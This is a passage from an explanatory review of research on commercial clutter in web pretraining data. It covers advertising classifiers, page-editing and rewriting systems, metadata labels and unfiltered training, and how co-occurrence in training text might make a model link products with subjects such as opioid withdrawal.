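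The researchers left a comparison with random removal for future work, so it isn't certain that choosing the bad lines mattered. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and HellaSwag was the only benchmark.

### Classifiers trained to find advertising

Several teams, mostly in China, have trained classifiers specifically to find advertisements. *PanGu-α* (2021), which introduces the Chinese model of the same name, describes a fastText filter trained on 10,000 junk pages hand-picked from Common Crawl, with text from a high-quality Chinese collection as the good examples.

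*Yuan 1.0* (2021) describes a classifier based on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, that sorted text into high quality, low quality and advertisements. The classifier removed about 2 TB, half of it as advertisements, and the final dataset held 5.02 TB. Reviewers found little high-quality text in samples of the removed advertisements. Duplicates made up 12.6% of the advertisements and 2.4% of the good text, so deduplication alone would have missed most of the advertising.

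The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a stricter policy. People labelled samples for a BERT classifier and marked a text as low quality even if only part of it was advertising. A classifier that learned this rule well would discard the nurse's whole article because of the capsule box. On subjects where many good pages carry affiliate boxes, such a filter could remove a lot of accurate information.

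Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) built the English dataset *WanJuan-CC* with what appears to be the same system. Both projects report 36,289 blocked words and blocklists of about 13 million domains. The advertisement classifier and a fluency classifier together removed about half of the documents left after the earlier steps, but the paper doesn't give separate figures for each.

Jin and colleagues then compared models with 3 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of WanJuan-CC or RefinedWeb. Training on WanJuan-CC gave better results on four of six tests, including LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage (62.2% against 58.7%). Results were worse on HellaSwag (58.1% against 60.7%) and slightly worse on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The datasets also differ in their rules and safety filters, and Jin and colleagues removed 90% of documents as duplicates, so the comparison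 can't isolate the effect of removing advertisements.

### Small models that edit pages

ProX, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other laboratories, uses a small language model to write a short cleaning program for each page. In *Programming Every Example*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 models label sample pages, and trained models with 0.3 to 1.7 billion parameters to copy the Llama models' decisions. The small model first decides whether to keep the page, then goes through it in chunks and can delete lines or replace strings of text.

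Separating these steps makes it possible to see what cleaning inside a page adds. Zhou and colleagues trained models with 750 million parameters on about 26 billion tokens and averaged their scores on ten tests:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original RedPajama-V2 text | 42.1 |
| Best set of fixed rules | 42.8 |
| ProX, dropping whole pages | 43.5 |
| ProX, dropping pages and editing the rest | 44.6 |

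Editing the remaining pages added 1.1 points, nearly as much as dropping bad pages had. This is better evidence for cleaning within pages than the GPT-2 experiment, because the models were larger and were scored on ten tests. But the edits also removed menus, page numbers and meaningless links, and the researchers didn't measure the effect of removing advertising separately.

ProX's gains were smaller on data that was already cleaner. For 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on about 50 billion tokens, it added 3.1 points on C4, 2.4 on FineWeb, 1.7 on DCLM and 0.9 on FineWeb-Edu. It kept only 23 to 29% of RedPajama-V2's tokens.

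Processing 60 billion tokens took about 192 hours on A100 chips. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take 48,000 hours. FineWeb-Edu's classifier took 6,000 hours to process the same amount, but it ran on faster chips.

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) built RefineX, a later system that only deletes text. They argue that ProX's training examples are unreliable because even large models struggle to write correct editing programs. They instead had Qwen2.5-72B, a large model from Alibaba, write a cleaned version of each page. Software then found the smallest set of edits that turned the original into the cleaned version and kept only the deletions.

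The researchers processed nearly 5 million pages this way and kept about 2 million examples to train a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model can delete whole lines or a string within a line, so it could remove a sponsored sentence from an otherwise useful paragraph, which a line filter can't do.

In tests with 750-million-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens, Bi and colleagues report average gains of 2.6 to 7.2% over the alternatives, which included fixed rules and ProX's editing step. As with ProX, the gain is the combined effect of removing every kind of text that the system filters out.

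### When rewriting makes an advertisement sound like fact

A language model can also rewrite a whole page. Some developers use models to turn web pages into cleaner prose or into questions and answers, and then train on the result. In one experiment in *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024), the researchers ran FineWeb-Edu's classifier on pages that a model had rephrased as questions and answers, to see whether the classifier could pick out a better subset.

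Bi and colleagues found that free rewriting improved the rated quality of text more than any other method they tried. But the models also changed sentence structure and added their own style, even when told not to, and they sometimes changed the meaning.

Such changes could hide the source of an advertising claim. The capsule pitch reads "We like this magnesium and herb night capsule because it is easy to take and will not leave you groggy", which at least shows that someone is recommending a product. A model asked for neutral prose might write that magnesium and herb capsules help people sleep during opioid withdrawal without making them drowsy. The result would look like medical information, and a filter that favours explanatory text might score it higher than the original.

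Rewriting could also leave each copy of a sales pitch worded differently, so that duplicate removal misses them. Developers can reduce this risk by removing duplicates and advertising before rewriting.

Deletion is safer but not completely safe. Removing only "We like" and "because it" from the pitch leaves a grammatical statement that this capsule is easy to take and won't leave you groggy. RefineX excluded examples with very short deletions from its training data, which makes this edit less likely.

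These examples show that rewriting can turn an advertisement into an apparent fact, but neither they nor benchmark gains show how often this happens.

### CuraWeb's separate scores and template search

*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2-trillion-token English dataset from the Chinese company Meituan. It uses nine quality scores instead of one. GPT-4o rated 500,000 pages on properties such as writing, coherence, safety, knowledge and practical helpfulness, and a model with 300 million parameters learned to copy the ratings.

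Using several scores makes it easier to catch polished sales text. The system first drops pages that score badly on writing, coherence, completeness or safety. A fluent sales page could pass that step, but the system later adds up the scores for knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning, each from 0 to 3, and drops pages that total 1 or less. Under the scoring instructions, pages dominated by promotional content get 0 for educational value. The nurse's article would probably pass this later step easily with the capsule box still in it, because each score applies to the whole page.

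The safety score could cause a different problem on sensitive subjects. GPT-4o is instructed to give the lowest score to text that "involves serious issues such as cheating, drugs, gambling". This should remove many casino pages, but it could also remove an article about treating addiction if GPT-4o applies the wording literally.

CuraWeb also looks for templated pages that MinHash misses. The software converts each page into an embedding and compares pages with similar content. Each close match adds 2 to 8 points to a page, depending on the similarity, and the software removes the page once it has 10. One match is never enough, but a templated locksmith page would have thousands of close matches and quickly reach the limit.

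This step removed 19.4% of the documents that remained after MinHash. Some templates had produced hundreds of thousands of pages, but templated pages can contain real information that changes from page to page, as in Li and colleagues' example of tax-rate pages for different places. Even with the points system, 28% of the matches in the most similar group were false positives, according to GPT-4o's labels.

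Models with 3 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens from CuraWeb averaged 48.1 on ten tests, compared with 46.3 for DCLM, 45.7 for Nemotron-CC and 44.3 for FineWeb-Edu. After a trillion tokens, CuraWeb led DCLM by 2.0 points. The largest gains were in knowledge and mathematics, while DCLM and Nemotron-CC did slightly better on HellaSwag.

The researchers also tested parts of the system separately. Replacing the learned filters with strict rules gave similar scores but kept only about half as much text. Leaving out the search for similar content lowered the scores, and they attribute the drop to templated pages. This is some evidence that templated text harms general ability, but the same search also removes repeated copies of ordinary pages from different crawls, and the researchers didn't measure the two effects separately.

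CuraWeb's final selection favours pages with high knowledge scores. Health becomes the largest subject, at 9.1% of the dataset, and the share of shopping pages falls. As with FineWeb-Edu, the selection gives more weight to any clutter left on health pages.

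## Whether junk text costs a model knowledge of the good text

Commercial clutter could make a model worse even if the model never repeats it. Training on a locksmith page uses a step that could have gone to a medical article, and the model has a limited number of parameters for storing what it learns. Comparisons of cleaned and uncleaned web text can't isolate this effect, because cleaning removes more than advertising. Training models on invented facts allows a more precise test, because researchers know exactly how often each fact has appeared.

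### Stored facts in bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of fictional people. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. A program picks these at random, except for the working city, which follows from the employer. It then writes the biography from sentence templates, 50 per attribute, so the training data can describe the same person a thousand times in different words. Each appearance of a fact during training counts as one exposure.

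Because the facts are random, their information content is easy to calculate. There are about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations of attributes, so each person carries log₂(2.1 × 10¹⁴), or about 47.6 bits, besides the name. To estimate how much of this a model has stored, Allen-Zhu and Li measured its loss on the names and attributes alone, ignoring the stock phrases around them. For N people and a model with P parameters, the capacity ratio is

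R = [N · log₂(N₀/e^p₁) + N · log₂(S₀/e^p₂)] / P,

where N₀ is the number of possible names, S₀ is the number of attribute combinations, and p₁ and p₂ are the model's average losses per person on names and attributes. A model that knows every attribute has p₂ = 0 and gets credit for all 47.6 bits. If it only guesses at random, e^p₂ equals S₀ and the credit is zero.

Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after 100 times. Their depth and width made little difference.

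### Biographies mixed with junk

Allen-Zhu and Li then took an eighth of the training tokens from the biographies they wanted the model to learn. The other seven eighths described people from a pool of 100 million. In two of the settings, each person in that pool appeared 0.05 or 0.2 times on average, far too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The researchers trained for eight times as long, so the model still saw each useful fact 100 times.

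| Other text in the mix | Exposures per useful fact | Useful knowledge stored (100 exposures without junk = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 1 |
| 100 million people | 100 | 0.05 |
| 100 million people | 300 | 0.33 |
| 100 million people | 600 | 0.67 |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | 1 |
| 100 million people, with a marker on useful text | 100 | 0.5 |
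| 100 million people, with a marker on useful text | 300 | 1 |

At 1 bit per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters can hold the attributes of about 210,000 people, ignoring their names. A twentyfold loss reduces that to about 10,500. More exposures recover much of the loss, but the table understates what remains in the longer runs because it compares them all with 100 clean exposures. A model stores 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 clean exposures, so junk still reduces the amount stored after 1,000 exposures by a factor of about 2.6.

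Allen-Zhu and Li describe the effect as slower learning. The junk can't have filled the model's capacity, since the model memorised almost none of it. Learning probably slows because the useful and useless biographies look alike. After "was born on", training keeps pushing the model towards dates it will never use again, which may disturb the dates it has already stored. A special token at the start of each useful biography lets the model distinguish the text worth memorising, which would explain why adding the token cuts the loss of knowledge from twentyfold to twofold.

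### Which clutter resembles the harmful junk

The capsule pitch from the invented health site is more like the 1,000 constantly repeated people. Once a model predicts a repeated passage well, the penalty −log p is close to zero, and further copies barely change its parameters. A catalogue with millions of different serial numbers is closer to the harmful case, and Allen-Zhu and Li mention such numbers as an example of useless web text. The locksmith pages fall between the two, because a model would learn their fixed wording quickly, but the nine thousand business names and phone numbers would be new facts.

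Exact deduplication may therefore free little of a model's storage capacity, because the text it removes is the most repetitive. It still saves training steps, and Lee and colleagues found that it makes models copy less advertising.

Commercial clutter also makes up much less than seven eighths of a filtered training set. If a developer trains on a fixed number of tokens and 14% of them are clutter, a fact that would have had 100 exposures gets 86. That loss is small compared with a twentyfold one. Even a small share of clutter could also slow learning by the mechanism in the biography experiments, but those experiments all used the same seven-eighths mixture, so they don't show how large the effect would be at smaller shares.

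Rare facts can get lost among good text as well as among advertisements. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), researchers mixed invented biographies into FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. When the biographies made up a small share of the mixture, longer training barely helped. The number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially with 1/r, where r is the biographies' share.

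Dilution by junk text is much less likely to affect common facts than rare ones. Allen-Zhu and Li think it plausible that the capital of the United States appears a million times in one pass through Common Crawl, while the interactions of a rarely prescribed drug may appear on only a few hundred pages.

### Labelling pages with their source

Allen-Zhu and Li suggested marking real web pages with their domain names, for example by putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. Developers normally discard a page's address before training. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that a model then has to tell sources apart mainly by style. Style is little help in recognizing a sales page written like a medical article.

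Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested domain names as labels on real web text. They put the domain before each page for the first 90% of training, without training the model to predict it, and left the domain out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. With 1.6 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens from DCLM, the labelled model averaged 56.7 on ten tests, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary one. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match the labelled model. Labels also helped at sizes from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, although the researchers ran each experiment only once.

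Replacing each domain with a random string worked equally well, so the model doesn't need a reputable name, only a label shared by pages from the same domain.

Later experiments found narrower benefits. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. A model trained with full web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. When the prompts had no examples, the average scores were 46.9 for the model trained with addresses and 46.7 for the one trained without. The researchers couldn't reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method, perhaps because they used different data and test software, and they found no benefit from rough labels for quality or topic.

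More detailed labels did help in *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025). A quality score with one more digit sped up training about as much as an address did, but using both gave no further gain in the end. *KoCo* (2026) reports about 30% faster training with labels that place a document within a wider map of knowledge, and better scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In *MAPLE* (2026), labels gave a modest but consistent benefit on news text, and most of it probably came from the address.

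Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. They generated text from artificial grammars and labelled it with the rules used to generate it. A model trained without labels correctly completed unlabelled text 81% of the time when given the first five symbols, while a model trained with full labels never did. When given 25 symbols, they succeeded 82% and 83% of the time, respectively. Training with labels made the model worse at working out the type of text from a short opening. Both models had about the same average loss on unlabelled text, so that measure didn't reveal the problem.

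A domain label could separate a locksmith site from a hospital's site, but it can't separate the capsule box from the nurse's article, because both have the same address. It could also be misleading on hijacked subdomains, where casino spam would be labeled with a respectable company's name.

Labels may be more useful after training. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses before test questions and gave no worked examples. On a test of common sense, their model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. In principle, a user could steer a model away from shopping sites in the same way.

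### Training on the unfiltered crawl

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, conclude that with enough compute, "the best data filter is no data filter". They took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They varied how long each model trained, often passing over the same text many times, and compared the best results from each dataset.

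The researchers tested five filters on the smallest sample. The loosest required a few common English words and kept 50% of the tokens. An English-language filter kept 28%, a reproduction of RefinedWeb's rules kept 13%, and the full DCLM recipe kept 2.1%. The fifth removed repetitive pages. They measured average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts, so this test gave raw web text no obvious advantage.

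With little compute, training on the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best when trained on it, but the model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better with it than with data from the four looser filters.

DCLM's recipe left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, so a large model may have run out of new text. Mohri and colleagues checked this by giving the model 100 million tokens of DCLM text, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results with enough training. The comparison is also weak evidence about advertising, because the English filter alone removed 72% of the tokens, and much of that was probably ordinary text in other languages.

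They also added deliberately bad text, either random strings from a vocabulary of 10,000 made-up words or extra web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds hurt the smallest model, but the damage shrank as models grew. The model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when the mixture had eight times as much shuffled text as normal text. That mixture hadn't caught up by the end of training, although the researchers expect that it would.

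Larger samples needed more passes before the unfiltered text produced the better model. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. From these crossing points, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full 240 trillion tokens would beat using RefinedWeb's filtering at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. They extrapolated from samples at most 1/24,000 the size of the full collection, and their estimate doesn't cover DCLM's stricter filter. The experiments also left out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and any training after pretraining.

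A developer with more good text than the training budget can cover still has reason to filter. The argument for keeping everything applies when the developer would otherwise run short of good text and have to repeat it many more times.

### When poor text gives wrong answers

Mohri and colleagues expect text with wrong answers to do harm even with unlimited compute. A model trained on text that often gives Copenhagen as the capital of France will probably learn that error. To see how common such errors are, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions and had GPT-5 mini judge them. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported the right answer, 0.23 contradicted it, and 14.30 were related but did neither. An advertisement for a useless remedy could easily fall into that last group, so these counts are a poor measure of commercial skew.

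The researchers also give a simple formula for when a filter helps. It assumes that a well-trained model's probability for an answer equals that answer's share among similar passages in the training data. Let P be the share with the right answer, r the fraction of right passages that the filter keeps, and w the fraction of wrong ones. Filtering then improves the loss by

−log(P + (1 − P) · w/r).

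The filter helps only if w is smaller than r. Suppose 90% of the passages about sleep during opioid withdrawal recommend a proper treatment and 10% recommend the capsule. A filter that removes half of the capsule passages and nothing else improves the loss by −log(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 0.05. A page filter that also removes 90% of the good passages, because product boxes surround them, has w/r = 0.5/0.1 = 5 and makes the loss worse by 0.34.

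### A model trained only on sales text

Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, sorted web text by type and trained a separate model on each type. The text came from HPLT v2, a collection drawn from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. They used the version with duplicates removed but no further cleaning, so that cleaning rules wouldn't affect some types more than others. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. The scores below are average accuracies on nine tests.

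| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Song lyrics and poems | 0.358 |
| Machine translations | 0.374 |
| Advertisements and commercial sites | 0.393 |
| News | 0.418 |
| Instructions and recipes | 0.447 |
| Opinion, including reviews | 0.447 |
| Descriptions of things and people | 0.452 |
| Unsorted mixture | 0.457 |
| FineWeb | 0.466 |
| Best combination of types | 0.475 |

The model trained on text written to sell came third from last, and it did worse than random guessing on the harder of two sets of science questions. It still learned something, since its average score rose from 0.336 after 2 billion tokens to 0.393 at the end, but the model trained on the unsorted mixture improved more, from 0.342 to 0.457.

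These scores show that training on sales text alone works worse than training on the unsorted mixture, but not that a small amount of sales text does damage. Almost every type of text scored below the mixture when used alone, including news, which few people would call junk. The direct test would have been to train a model on the mixture with only the commercial text removed, which Myntti and colleagues didn't do. Their best combination left out commercial text, but it also left out news, forums and several other types.

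The best combination included opinion, and adding it to instructions and descriptions raised the score from 0.466 to 0.475. Opinion includes reviews, some of which probably earn a commission, so the best combination may still contain text with a commercial purpose.

### Why the results differ

Allen-Zhu and Li found that junk text reduced a model's knowledge of the good text by a factor of twenty, while Mohri and colleagues found that shuffled pages can help. The experiments differ in most of the conditions that matter.

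| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Mohri and colleagues | Myntti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 million to 0.5 billion | 15 million to 7 billion | 1.71 billion |
| Poor text | biographies that look like the useful ones | raw web pages, random strings, shuffled pages | only advertisements and commercial sites |
| Repetition | 100 to 1,000 exposures per useful fact | up to more than 100 passes | about one pass |
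| Measure | recall of particular facts | mainly average loss on general text | average of nine tests |

In these results, junk text did less harm when the model saw the good text more times. In the biography experiments, most of the loss disappeared as exposures increased, and the unfiltered crawl outperformed filtered data only after long training. Model size probably matters too, since larger models were less affected by the random strings and shuffled pages. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle good and bad text with separate parts of its network, provided it can tell them apart. Random strings are easy to distinguish from good text, but a fluent sales pitch for capsules in the middle of a nurse's article is much harder, as are the unmarked biographies.

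The choice of measure can completely hide a loss of knowledge. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, two of which state a rare medical fact, and the model's probability for each of those two falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The average loss rises by 2 × ln(10)/1,000, or less than 0.005, even though the model has nearly lost the fact. Similarly, in a test of 10,000 questions, ten wrong answers about drug withdrawal would lower the score by 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the differences Li and colleagues saw between repeated runs of the same experiment. Changes this small would also be undetectable in the averages that Ma and colleagues reported for better extraction and Henriksson and colleagues reported for line-by-line cleaning.

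Mohri and colleagues measured a small case of this. Adding twice as much shuffled text as normal text lowered their model's average loss over whole documents, but not its loss on the first token, which the model must predict before it has any evidence of whether the text is shuffled.

Their explanation of why shuffled text helps also matters for which associations a model learns. If the words of "The capital of France is Paris" appear in random order, "France" and "Paris" still occur together, and a model can learn that they are connected. By the same reasoning, pages that improve a model's average loss could also teach it to connect opioid withdrawal with the capsule.

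## How a block that keeps appearing beside a subject could become an association

A model learns to connect a product with a subject only if training rewards it for predicting the product's name after the subject has come up. A product box inside or below an article on opioid withdrawal can provide that reward if it falls in the same context window as the article (the stretch of text the model processes at once) and appears with that subject more often than with others.

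### Sharing a context window

Most web articles are short enough to meet the first condition. Freeburg (2026) calculates in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* that four recent model families, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were trained on windows of at most 8,192 tokens for over 95% of their pretraining tokens. The invented health page is about 1,000 words, or perhaps 1,400 tokens, so the nurse's article and the capsule pitch would normally share a window. On a very long page, the window could end before the box begins.

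Developers usually pack several short documents into one window, and many let the model use one document to predict the next. The capsule pitch might come just before a soup recipe from another site. These pairings are mostly accidental, so no particular one should recur often. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, still limited each chunk of training text to a single document so that their models wouldn't learn spurious links.

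The position of the box matters too. A box below the article trains the model to predict the capsule after the subject, but not the reverse. If the box comes after the third paragraph, the model also predicts the fourth paragraph with the capsule's name in its context. That probably adds little, because the first three paragraphs have already established the subject.

### Blocks that match the subject and blocks that don't

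Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

Here p(x) is the share of pages on the subject, p(y) is the share with the block, and p(x, y) is the share with both. Suppose a crawl has 10 million pages, of which 10,000 are about opioid withdrawal and 100,000 have the capsule box. Then p(x) is 0.001 and p(y) is 0.01.

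If sites place the box without regard to subject, it should appear on 1% of the withdrawal pages, or 100 of them. The share of all pages with both is then 0.00001, the product of the two separate shares, so the PMI is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the box instead appears on 4,000 withdrawal pages, the share with both is 0.0004, 40 times as high, and the PMI is log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits.

| Block | Pages with the block | Withdrawal pages with the block | PMI |
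|---|---|---|---|
| Footer on every page | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 0 bits |
| Box placed without regard to subject | 100,000 | 100 | 0 bits |
| Box matched to the subject | 100,000 | 4,000 | 5.3 bits |

These bits correspond to the penalty that training is designed to reduce. A model that ignored the subject would give the matched box a 1% chance on any page and incur a penalty of 6.6 bits wherever the box appeared. A model that used the subject would give it a 40% chance on withdrawal pages, for a penalty of 1.3 bits. The difference is the 5.3 bits. Using the subject slightly raises the penalty on the 6,000 withdrawal pages without the box, but still lowers it by an average of 1.7 bits across all withdrawal pages. Using the subject does not lower the penalty for the footer or the unmatched box, so training does not push the model to connect either with opioid withdrawal.

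The box can become tied to a subject without anyone matching the two on purpose. A health publisher with 100,000 pages, 4% of them about opioid withdrawal, would produce the same 4,000 withdrawal pages with the box by putting it on everything it publishes. Although the box would appear on every page of that site regardless of topic, it would be closely tied to health across the whole crawl because the publisher covers only health.

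PMI is a rough guide, partly because it doesn't account for how much evidence there is. If a rare disease and a rare product appeared together on one page in the crawl and neither appeared anywhere else, their PMI would be 23 bits. The number of pages with both therefore also matters. *Lexical Co-occurrence, Statistical Significance, and Word Association* (2010) compares several measures of word association and reports that PMI performed poorly.

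### Counts in the training data and what models know

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) provided early evidence in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that the number of training documents mentioning two things together affects what a model knows. For each of many quiz questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of questions right when about ten documents mentioned both and more than 55% right when about 10,000 did.

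Questions about rare facts could simply be harder, so the researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4 after deleting every document that matched any of a sample of questions. Compared with a model trained on all of C4, it did much worse on questions that originally had many matching documents. The deletions cut both C4 and the length of training by about 30%, which made the model slightly worse overall, but the drop on those questions was much larger.

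The researchers read 300 of the matching documents and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained something relevant, and the remaining 40% only mentioned both names, as a page with an unrelated product box might.

Gottesman and colleagues later counted more precisely. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on a version of Wikipedia in which software had marked every mention of a person, place or other entity, including pronouns. The number of chunks that mentioned both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the number that mentioned either one, or the subject's popularity with Wikipedia readers. But their largest model forgot some facts it had seen more than 1,000 times and learned others it had seen fewer than ten times.

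Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how models store such pairs. For some relations, such as a country and its largest city, a single linear transformation turns a model's internal representation of the first into its representation of the second. How well this worked correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often the pairs appeared in the same training sequence. The transformation worked almost perfectly once a relation's pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B.

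The matched box would reach all three of these counts, but each count is an average for a whole relation between facts, and a capsule and opioid withdrawal may not belong to any such relation. Merullo and colleagues left out looser links for a similar reason. For instance, models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't map to "man" the way "France" maps to "Paris".

### Changing the data to move an association

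The most direct test is to edit the training data and see whether the model changes. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues did this in *Rewriting History* (2025) with OLMo 2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. They took a saved copy of each model from early in pretraining, altered the next batch of documents, and repeated that part of the training.

Researchers first replaced documents that mentioned both halves of a fact the model was about to learn, which made up 0.5 to 4.7% of the batch. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half, which was 17 to 44% of the batch. When they moved documents with both halves into an earlier batch, the model learned the facts sooner. Joint mentions therefore cause some of the learning,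 but the model can also draw on earlier batches or on indirect connections.

A second experiment is closer to the commercial case because it concerns a tendency rather than a fact. The models were better at identifying whom "he" or "she" referred to when the pronoun fitted a stereotype about the person's profession. Nadkarni and colleagues found documents that mentioned these professions and swapped the gender of the pronouns that fitted the stereotype. Retraining on the edited documents reduced the bias in both models.

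The researchers changed pronouns anywhere in a document, whether or not they referred to the person with that profession. Because some of them did, the experiment doesn't prove that being on the same page is enough to create an association. A capsule in a separate box has a weaker grammatical link to the article than a pronoun has to a nurse or developer in the same sentence.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares OLMo 2 with simple models built entirely from counts in its training data. On a task that measures associations, OLMo 2's predictions followed the distribution in the data. The researchers counted two words as occurring together only if they were in the same sentence, or in the same piece of a sentence if it was longer than 20 words. By that count, the capsule's name would never occur together with the words in the nurse's paragraphs. The researchers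 did not test how much an association weakens when the two names are several paragraphs apart.

### Frequency without a match

A block with a PMI of zero can still affect a model, because it makes a name appear more often in training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Models with 163 million parameters were trained on ordinary text plus a small amount of practice material. With the right amount of practice material, the models went through three phases. At first they chose the name that had appeared more often in training. Later they relied on which name came first or last in the question, and finally they learned to compare the countries' sizes.

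The researchers weakened the first phase by choosing training text in which all the countries appeared about equally often, so uneven frequencies caused that phase. Even late in training, models trained on text with ordinary frequencies did better when the right answer was also the more common name.

The much larger OLMo 2 32B went through similar phases. Chan and colleagues tested it on 18 kinds of comparison after its first 9 billion training tokens, and name frequency best predicted its choice in 15 of them. These included eight of the nine comparisons in which the model had to pick the smaller item, where the more common name is usually wrong.

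If the same bias applies to products, a capsule that appears on 100,000 pages about all sorts of subjects could have an advantage over a rarely mentioned one, whatever the subject. That would be a general preference for the name, not an association with opioid withdrawal. Frequency also shapes a model's vocabulary, which is how phrases from Chinese gambling spam ended up in GPT-4o's.

### Associations that ignore "not"

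Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, studied what a model learns when two names repeatedly appear together. They further trained Llama 3 and Gemma models on invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria. One set of texts stated each fact directly in ten wordings. The other referred to the right answer only indirectly, for example by a colour, and mentioned other cities just as often.

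After training on the direct statements, the models strongly preferred Copperton to other cities as the capital of Andoria. But they gave Copperton nearly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". The Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters answered every simple question correctly but only 39% of those that required combining two facts. Training on the indirect texts raised that 39% to 93%.

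A shallow association like this could still affect a recommendation, since a model can name a product without reasoning. The association could also come from text that argues against the product, because an article warning that the capsule does nothing for opioid withdrawal mentions both together, just as the advertisement does. However, Zhang and colleagues used small sets of repetitive text, and the variety of a full web crawl probably helps a model learn what sentences mean as well as which words they contain.

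### Traces of a dataset in generated text

Models also reproduce the overall character of their training data. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a classifier to tell whether a text came from RefinedWeb, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu, and it was right 89.8% of the time. They then generated text from three base models, each trained on one of these datasets and prompted only with a single starting token. The classifier matched the generated text to the right dataset 89.2% of the time.

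A model trained on a mixture of books, code, Wikipedia and web pages also generated these kinds of text in roughly the same proportions. A dataset with more advertising should therefore produce a base model that writes more of it. Mansour and Heckel found much less advertising in DCLM and FineWeb-Edu than in C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, but they didn't report how much advertising the models generated.

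The classifier relied on layout, vocabulary and subject matter. For C4 and FineWeb, removing the layout cut its accuracy from 87% to 72%. Recognising a dataset therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned any particular link between a product and a subject. A base model could generate advertisements as often as they appear in its training data without including them in its medical explanations.

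### Headings that mark sales text

A model might link a product to the sales text around it rather than to the page's subject, partly because sales text often comes with a recognisable cue. If a sleep capsule's name nearly always follows the heading "Our pick for restless nights", the model can learn to predict the name from that heading. A person who asks how to sleep during opioid withdrawal doesn't type the heading, so the capsule may remain unlikely to appear in the answer.

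Freeburg's experiments on books show that models use headings in this way. Deleting chapter labels made the prose after them harder to predict for all five base models (0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters) in the main test. In *Moby-Dick*, the effect was largest in the first 16 tokens after a chapter break and undetectable beyond about 1,000 tokens. Writing the label as plain text instead of with heading symbols made no measurable difference to how the models used the preceding text. The models almost never added labels of their own when they continued a text whose labels Freeburg had deleted.

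The comparison with chapter labels is imperfect, but it suggests that cleaning could have a side effect. C4's punctuation rule can remove the heading from a product box, and jusText can remove the button, but both can leave the pitch. If the pitch also survives duplicate removal, the model trains on text where it comes directly after the nurse's advice. Removing part of a block could therefore create a stronger association than leaving all of it, although none of these researchers tested this.

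### Competition from better sources

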